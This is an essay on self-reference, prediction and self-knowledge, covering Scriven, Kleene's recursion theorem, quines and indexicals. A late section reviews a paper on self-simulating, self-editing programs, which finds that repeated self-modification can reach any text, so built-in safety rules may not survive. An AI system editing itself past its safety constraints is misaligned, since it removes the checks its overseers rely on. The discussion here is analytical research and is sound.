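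Scriven proposed an experiment on himself to show that people can defy predictions. Someone predicts aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. The predictor only guesses, but even an all-knowing predictor would have to choose left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching the all-knowing predictor's choice. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in a thousand. Scriven called this ability "free will", but the two-lamp machine also has it.

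He concluded that his argument refutes determinism if the word means that every choice is predictable in principle, but not if it means that exact laws govern every choice. Under such laws, we could still explain afterwards exactly why the chooser turned right.

But Scriven went too far in claiming that the information implies no prediction. The text of the 50-character program and the rules of Python imply that it prints 1, even though the bad forecaster gets this wrong. Scriven needed to distinguish what the information implies from what a particular predictor can correctly derive from it.

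The chooser also needs more time than the predictor, because it has to repeat the predictor's calculation and then react. If the predictor works by simulating the chooser, that simulation must include the chooser's simulation of the predictor, and neither calculation finishes. Some of Scriven's critics therefore treated the problem as a race between calculators. We can avoid the race by making the predictor announce its prediction at a fixed time before the choice, so that the chooser doesn't have to calculate anything.

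### Predicting from outside and from inside

The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers took this approach in 2010. In their version, a predictor inside a deterministic universe writes down 0 or 1, and a second system reads the prediction and does the opposite. They compare this predictor with one outside the universe.

P is the number that the inside predictor writes, and A is the number that the other system then chooses. The laws and starting state of the universe fix both. An outside predictor can work them out and set its own prediction, P*, equal to A, because P* isn't an event in the universe and so has no effect on A. If P is 0, then A is 1, and the outside predictor correctly predicts 1.

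The inside predictor is correct only if its prediction, P, equals the other system's action, A. The laws already fix both numbers, so their equality is an extra condition that may or may not hold. If the other system always does the opposite of what is predicted, then A = 1 − P, and the two differ whether P is 0 or 1. They are always equal if the system does whatever the prediction states.

Programming languages show the same difference between inside and outside. A language whose loops all have a fixed length can't be used to write its own interpreter, but a Python program can run every program in that language and so predict its output.

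Rummens and Cuypers's argument shows that determinism can be true even though a particular prediction made inside the universe is bound to fail. It doesn't show that predictions from inside usually fail. Astronomers predict Jupiter's position very well because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that true predictions are exceptional when an event depends on the prediction, but the count of reactions doesn't support this, since most reactions have at least one fixed point. In 1968, the philosopher Alvin Goldman described a deterministic world in which someone reads a correct book of their own life and still does everything in it.

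They also suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear. For example, you might go along with a friend's prediction but defy one from somebody trying to manipulate you. They acknowledge that this may not amount to free will, because a simple program could follow the same policy.

### Why an inside predictor fails

Ismael argues that determinism doesn't guarantee anyone inside the universe the complete knowledge of the past that would seem to let Laplace's intelligence predict the two-lamp machine. In Newton's physics, no list of past events fixes the future by itself. We also have to know that the list is complete, because one more distant object could change the outcome. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what happens on your desk in an hour may depend on signals that haven't reached you yet. If a star half a light-hour away flared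 just now, you couldn't know in time to include the flare in a prediction you make now.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that a predictor doesn't need to know these things, because it could guess them correctly by luck. He imagines a small universe made of a grid of cells, with simple laws and clearly marked edges. A predictor travels around gathering information about every cell, and correctly guesses that nothing lies beyond the edges. It then seems to have everything it needs to calculate which lamp the machine will light, but its prediction must still fail if the machine receives it and works properly.

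Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view that laws of nature summarise everything that happens rather than make it happen. Those events include the predictor's mistake and the machine's response, so the predictor can't already have the correct summary and use it to make that mistake. Dorst admits that this works only if the future doesn't exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with relativity. Other philosophers think there is nothing to explain, because a correct prediction would be a logical contradiction.

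Dorst is right that ignorance can't be the whole explanation, but Ismael gives another reason, which applies to the lucky guesser too. To calculate from the past which lamp will light, the predictor has to know what the machine will receive, which is the same prediction it is trying to calculate. If it calculates step by step, it has to simulate its own calculation, which it can't finish in time. If it finds a shortcut and reaches an answer, the machine makes that answer false. This explanation holds whatever the laws of nature are.

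The physicist Seth Lloyd has used the halting problem to explain why we feel free. He treats a person as a Turing machine trying to predict its own decision. No general method can determine whether such a machine will ever decide, and in general the machine can't learn its decision faster than by making it. Ismael replies that this misses the point, because even if you had a quick and accurate simulation of your decision, you could look at the result and do the opposite. The halting problem rules out a method that works for every machine, but many individual machines are easy to predict. Doing the opposite can defeat even a single prediction about a very simple machine, but only if the machine receives the prediction.

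### Facts that depend on a prediction

Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, published online in August 2025, separates interference from two more familiar obstacles to knowledge. A wall that blocks your view hides something that is there anyway. Letting air out of a tyre while checking its pressure changes the pressure, but the tyre had a definite pressure beforehand. Interference occurs when the fact itself depends on how someone represents it. In Ismael's example, a computer has to answer whether its next answer will be "no". It can't answer correctly, like the light that can't report that it is showing "no", but another computer could, and so could the same computer later.

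Interference can also make an answer true. If the question is whether the answer will be "yes", either "yes" or "no" would be correct. Ismael compares decisions to answers of this kind. A chess program that tries to calculate how its game will go soon reaches its own next move, which it hasn't chosen yet. Any legal move is consistent with the information it has, and whichever one it chooses becomes the correct prediction. Another copy of the program, watching the game, could calculate that move.

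People can still predict themselves. Ismael's husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and she can predict her own behaviour too, in her words, "if I choose to do what I predict". The program `print(7);print(7)` gets its forecast right in the same way, since the first 7 is the forecast and the second is the output that matches it.

Ismael goes further and argues that interference makes the future open for us, not just unknown. The philosopher Zijian Zhu objects that this confuses unstable beliefs about a fact with an unstable fact. Ismael replies by comparing a detective who keeps changing their mind about who committed a crime with a patient who keeps changing their mind about whether to have a risky operation. The detective's thoughts don't affect who committed the crime, but whether the patient has the operation depends on what the patient thinks, so Ismael argues that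 we can't separate that fact from the patient's thoughts about it.

The difference between the two cases doesn't settle whether the patient's decision is already determined. The 50-character program's output also depends on a forecast of that output, and would have been different if the forecast had been. Yet anyone can work out that the program will print 1 by counting its characters, whether or not someone ever runs it. Ismael accepts that the patient's future can be open in her sense even if the laws of physics are deterministic. She rejects the assumption that an outsider's view of the whole universe is more accurate than the view of someone who still has to decide. Her claim concerns which point of view we should treat as basic, and neither the two-lamp machine nor the recursion theorem can establish it.

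## Self-description and self-knowledge

A program that has its complete text may still be unable to predict its own output, so having the text is not the same as knowing everything about itself. In a modest sense of "know", a program knows a fact about itself if it works the fact out by a reliable method and can use the result. The 41-character program that prints its own length knows its length in this sense, but `print(8)` does not.

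### Recognising one's own text

Case describes a program e that outputs 1 if its input is exactly e's own text and 0 if it is anything else. By the recursion theorem, e can make a self-copy, and it then only has to compare the input with that copy. The 49-character Python program that recognises its own text works in this way. It could pick that text out of a library of a billion programs without a mistake. But it recognises only the exact text. Suppose we add a space before the program's last percent sign:

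```
s='s=%r;print(input()==s%%s)';print(input()==s %s)
```

Python ignores the space, so the new program assembles the same 49-character text as the old one and compares the input with that. Both programs print "True" for that text, which is the old program's own, and "False" for everything else, including the text of the new program. The new program therefore prints "False" for its own text, even though it behaves identically to the old one.

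A programmer could make the first program ignore spaces outside quotation marks, or convert all variable names to a standard form before comparing. It would then recognise infinitely many rewritten versions of itself, but never all of them. Behaving like a given program is a property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no program can answer yes to exactly those programs that behave as it does. Testing can eventually find an input on which two programs give different answers, if one exists, but no finite number of tests can show that they agree on every input.

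### Wiring diagrams and general descriptions

Case calls a machine's program text or complete wiring diagram a low-level self-model. High-level self-knowledge consists of general facts about what the machine does. His example for a machine is "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function", meaning a larger input always gives a larger output. His example for a person is "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time".

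He considers the low-level model more basic because a machine may be able to use it to prove high-level facts. For example, a program might read a whole number n and print 2n + 1. Its text shows that adding 1 to the input adds 2 to the output, so the function it computes is strictly increasing. We can't work out the program from that fact alone, because infinitely many programs compute strictly increasing functions.

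But a machine can't always find such a proof. The machine reasons in some mathematical theory, which we'll assume includes ordinary arithmetic and has proofs that a program can check. We can write a program that takes n and outputs 0 if n is the code number of a proof of a contradiction in that theory, and n + 1 otherwise. This function is strictly increasing if and only if the theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if the theory is consistent, the program computes a strictly increasing function but can't prove this in the theory, even when it has its own full text. A stronger theory might prove it, but we could then write a similar program for that theory.

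A wiring diagram of someone's brain wouldn't show that they wake up grumpy 85% of the time unless we also knew about their late nights and noisy neighbours. Case thinks that people are probably machines, and that their expected behaviour is computable if the world is discrete and quantum-mechanical, with computable probabilities. Even then, the computation would need data about the person's surroundings, whereas the person can find the 85% figure by keeping a diary. A low-level model like the wiring diagram is more basic in that, together with the other relevant facts, it determines the high-level facts, but people usually learn about themselves without it.

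A program can also make true high-level statements without knowing anything about itself:

```
print("I always print one line.")
```

The statement is true, but the program prints it without checking it. The programmer could have written `print("I never print anything.")` instead, which would print a false statement, also without checking it.

### Case's proposal about human reflection

*Machine Self-Reference* presents the robot with the mirror as a possible model of "perfect (low-level) self knowledge". People have nothing like this, since we can't see our own neurons by thinking about them. Case models human reflection with the later version of the robot, which has an adjustable mirror attached to its front.

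He assumes that conscious thoughts and feelings always involve a faint kind of perception. On this view, inner speech is like faintly hearing a voice or feeling one's own vocal tract move, and emotions involve sensing changes in the body. Mental images use some of the same brain mechanisms as vision. He cites experiments in which real and imagined pictures produced the same unusual perceptual effects.

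In people, the part of the brain that receives sensory information plays the role of the mirror. The brain stores material from earlier perceptions, alters it, and sends it back to be perceived again. It can also adjust how much attention it gives to this material and to the outside world. This would explain why we can't introspect our synapses, since information about them never arrived through the senses. Case recommends that brain scientists look for parts of the brain that correspond to the parts of his robot.

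The proposal keeps the mirror but not the complete model. The recursion theorem lends the proposal little support, because a person who goes over a conversation in their head isn't working on the text of their own program. By Case's distinction, people have some high-level self-knowledge without the low-level model he considers more basic.

He also suggests that reflection "quite possibly" evolved because it allowed brains to be more compact and helped their owners win survival games. He finds both benefits in the recursion theorem but offers no evidence that they apply to brains. There is better evidence that an incomplete self-model can be useful. He cites a 2006 experiment by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, in which robots used self-models to compensate for injuries that affected their movement.

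Case explicitly leaves out awareness and qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the painfulness of pain. He uses the adjustable mirror to describe which information a person can perceive, but does not explain why perceiving it feels like anything.

### Which listing is mine?

A robot that finds a complete listing of its program on a board still has to recognise the listing as its own. Perry (1979) describes the same difficulty in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar up and down the aisles of a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess, and eventually realised that he was that shopper.

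Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, or when or where. If we replace it with "John Perry", the belief no longer explains why he stopped unless we add that he believed he was John Perry, which brings the indexical back.

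Even a true belief about the right person isn't enough for self-knowledge. Perry imagines seeing himself in mirrors at the ends of the aisle without recognising himself. He points at the reflection and correctly says, "He is making a mess," but then speeds up to catch the man.

He also imagines two lost campers who both believe every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about which lake is in front of them. A program listing is like the guidebook. While the 40-character program that prints the 31-character quine is running, its memory contains the quine's complete text. When the quine runs, it assembles the same text in memory. The text is a self-description only in the second case, and nobody could tell which case they were looking at by examining the 31 characters. Adding "this is your own text" to the listing wouldn't help, because anyone who copied the listing to another machine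 would copy those words too.

The construction in Kleene's theorem ensures that the program e always gives its own text to the task p, which takes a program text as one of its inputs. The instructions of p don't check where the text came from. In effect, the builder has designated it as e's own. This can go wrong, as in the recogniser with the extra space, which has another program's text where its own should be.

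Millikan (2021), in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revised version of a 1990 essay, argues that a machine doesn't need an inner word for "I". To understand an indexical, you already have to know the relevant context. If a postcard says "I am leaving for a few days in Rome", you have to know who wrote it to learn who is leaving. Millikan's inner term for herself doesn't depend on context in this way, because it always refers to her. It is special because it connects directly to her abilities to act, as it stands for the one person whose arm she can raise just by deciding to.

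Suppose a robot stores two program listings, its own and a neighbour's, and can edit the first and restart itself from the edited version. The first listing functions as the robot's own because editing it changes what the robot does next, whether or not it is labelled "mine".

Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, says that he never meant to claim that people need an inner indexical, and that he was interested in the information indexicals convey. If Jane rushes out of her office saying "The meeting starts now", her colleague understands why she is rushing, which he wouldn't if she had said "at noon". Jane needs no inner word for "now". Perception and action are already connected in the right way to the person who perceives and acts. Someone who sees a mug of beer on the table learns that it is in front of them, and by reaching for it and lifting it they bring the beer to their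 own mouth. The same movements work for anyone with arms and a mug in front of them, so a single design can serve millions of creatures.

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, also deny that indexical attitudes are essential for action, and offer explanations of actions without mentioning such attitudes. The robot gives their view some support, since we can explain how it edits its own program without saying that it has a belief about itself. But we still have to mention that the command acts on the robot that issues it.

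The recursion theorem shows that a machine can obtain a listing of its own program, but the listing doesn't identify the individual machine running it. If a thousand robots run the same program, each can obtain an accurate listing, but none could use it to find itself in a video of all thousand. A robot could find itself by raising an arm at random moments and seeing which robot in the video does the same.

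### Symbols that read themselves

A listing is also just a pattern of marks unless something can interpret it, which leads to another regress. Suppose you find an apple by using a picture of it in your head. Something in your head then has to look at the picture and understand it. If this inner viewer, traditionally called a homunculus or "little man", also uses inner pictures, it needs a viewer of its own, and so on without end, so that readers are nested within readers as maps were in the map of England.

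In 2015 Jochen Szangolies proposed a way out based on von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, reviewed the paper, and Szangolies explained his reasoning further in the comments:

1. The meaning of a symbol lies in the action it causes. In a grid of cells like von Neumann's, one pattern means something to a second pattern if it causes the second pattern to do something, such as build a third.
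2. A self-reproducing pattern contains its own description and causes itself to build a copy. It therefore means something to itself, with no need for a separate reader.
3. A perception can change the pattern so that it builds something else, for example a pattern that makes an animal reach for an apple. The original pattern is then about the apple, because reaching succeeds only if the apple is there.

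Von Neumann's constructor does end a regress, because it follows its instructions without having to understand them. But many simpler machines do that too. A punched card can make a loom weave a flower, though nothing in the loom understands the card. If the meaning of a symbol is the action it causes, the card already has meaning, and we don't need self-reproduction to explain it.

Szangolies would probably answer that the card has a meaning only for us. He makes a similar point about Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. The experimenter can see that the bell stands for food, but the dog knows only that it starts to salivate. The self-reproducing pattern is supposed to differ because it means something to itself. But the pattern only builds, just as the dog only salivates. The 31-character quine also copies itself, and nobody thinks it understands Python, so the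 fact that the pattern builds a copy of itself doesn't show that it understands anything.

A commenter asked whether a waterfall means something to the rock it strikes. Szangolies replied that the rock merely reacts, whereas an action can succeed or fail. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what counts as success or failure, and something else has to determine that, because a self-reproducing pattern follows fixed rules just as the rock does. Natural selection might do so, since patterns that misread their descriptions leave no working offspring. But that explanation would apply equally to animals with no self-reproducing patterns in their brains.

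The review in Conscious Entities praises the idea as a promising answer to the regress, but objects that actions don't settle exactly what a symbol means. You can make applesauce only if you have both an apple and a working stove, for example, so the symbol behind that action could mean either. Szangolies suggests looking for whatever both triggers the symbol and is necessary for the action. This rules out a pear, which might trigger the symbol but wouldn't make applesauce, and the stove, which is necessary but wouldn't trigger the symbol. That leaves the apple, but it also seems to leave the flesh of the apple, which contributes to the smell and is just as necessary for the sauce. Szangolies agrees that this part of his account needs more work.

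He has since argued that felt qualities, which no formal description can capture, help to fix what mental symbols are about. He has also cautioned that access to its own source code isn't enough for a program to know itself. His construction explains how a pattern can carry out its own description without an inner reader. To explain meaning as well, it depends either on the assumption that causing the right action is enough or on experience to supply what is missing.

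### A program that simulates and edits itself

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the recursion theorem to study whether AI systems could keep improving themselves. They define introspection as a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation, and make no claim about awareness. Their introspection program obtains its own text and simulates itself for at most T steps. A longer version also evaluates the record of the simulation, modifies the text and outputs the result as its successor.

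The limit of T steps prevents endless self-simulation because each copy completes fewer steps than the one that runs it, as with Wolpert's simulated laptops.

Even without the limit of T simulated steps, Kleene's version of the recursion theorem would provide a program, though the program might never halt. Zhang and colleagues say instead that the theorem wouldn't apply. One drawback of the limit, which they don't discuss, is that the simulated run always stops before it reaches its own evaluation, because the program evaluates itself only after simulating T steps. If the program is supposed to judge how well it does some job, it has to do the job before it starts simulating, or simulate only the part that does the job.

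They also make a slip in applying the theorem. They use Rogers's version, which gives a program that behaves like its own modified text. If the modification only adds a harmless space, every program satisfies this. To get a program that outputs its modified text, we need Kleene's version, with the whole cycle of simulating, evaluating and modifying as the task p. The slip is easy to repair, and their detailed construction does include a self-copy.

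Zhang and colleagues state three main results about such programs:

- **Any text is reachable.** Starting from an introspective program, a finite series of modifications can produce any program text whatever, so no safety rule written into the program is guaranteed to survive. Their proof lets us choose the rules for evaluating and modifying. A program whose own rule is to leave its text unchanged will never produce anything new, so the result shows what this design allows and not what every such program will do.
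- **Complete self-editing requires a self-description.** If a finite program can work out and make any chosen change to its own text, with nobody supplying the text from outside, it must contain an implicit description of itself and the means to unpack it. The proof uses the fact that a finite text can't contain a literal copy of itself as a smaller part.
- **No evaluator is always right.** By Rice's theorem, no procedure that always halts can decide for every program whether it performs well enough. Their program avoids this problem by judging only what happens within the time limit.

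Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it starts with this kind of introspection. They compare this requirement to the minimum size that von Neumann expected for machines that can build others as complicated as themselves. The results above don't establish the conjecture for AI systems in general. A program that receives its text from outside, like the BASIC program that uses LIST, could also edit and improve itself. They exclude such programs as not fully autonomous.

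### What language models can report about themselves

The second half of the paper surveys experiments on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. These experiments don't test the theorems. Zhang and colleagues use them to judge how far current models have four abilities that an introspective system would need:

| Ability | Evidence for it | Evidence of its limits |
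|---|---|---|
| Modelling one's own abilities | Larger models are better at judging whether their answers are correct | In one set of tests, models were weakest at recognising the limits of their abilities |
| Predicting one's own behaviour | A model predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained to do so | In a study of 21 models, their reports about grammar showed no special access to their own workings |
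| Detecting one's own errors | Models' stated confidence often matches their accuracy | Reflection sometimes reinforces a mistake |
| Improving oneself | Some systems rewrite the code that surrounds the model | The gains usually level off after a few rounds |

They call this combination "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They say that the evidence "does not establish" complete introspection, and that their assessment of current models doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

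They suggest three reasons for the limits. Models are not known to have access to all their own weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A single pass through a standard model allows only limited step-by-step computation, although a model can do more by writing out its reasoning. When a model reports uncertainty, it may be repeating how people talk about uncertainty, much as a program can print a sentence about itself without checking whether it is true.

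Parts of this argument are weaker than the survey. Zhang and colleagues say a model could represent its weights only approximately because weights are numbers, not symbols. But a computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits, so a program can copy the weights exactly and include them in a description of itself. The difficulty is giving the model access to that description and a way to use it. Zhang and colleagues also say true introspection requires a system to model its own self-modelling to any depth, but their own program can't do this because it stops after T steps.

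One of the studies they discuss proposes a stricter test, under which a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably or with less computation than an outside observer could. The program that prints its own length fails this test, because anyone with a copy of its text can count the 41 characters just as well. A language model might pass if it predicts its own behaviour better than another model can, even though it has never had access to its complete text.
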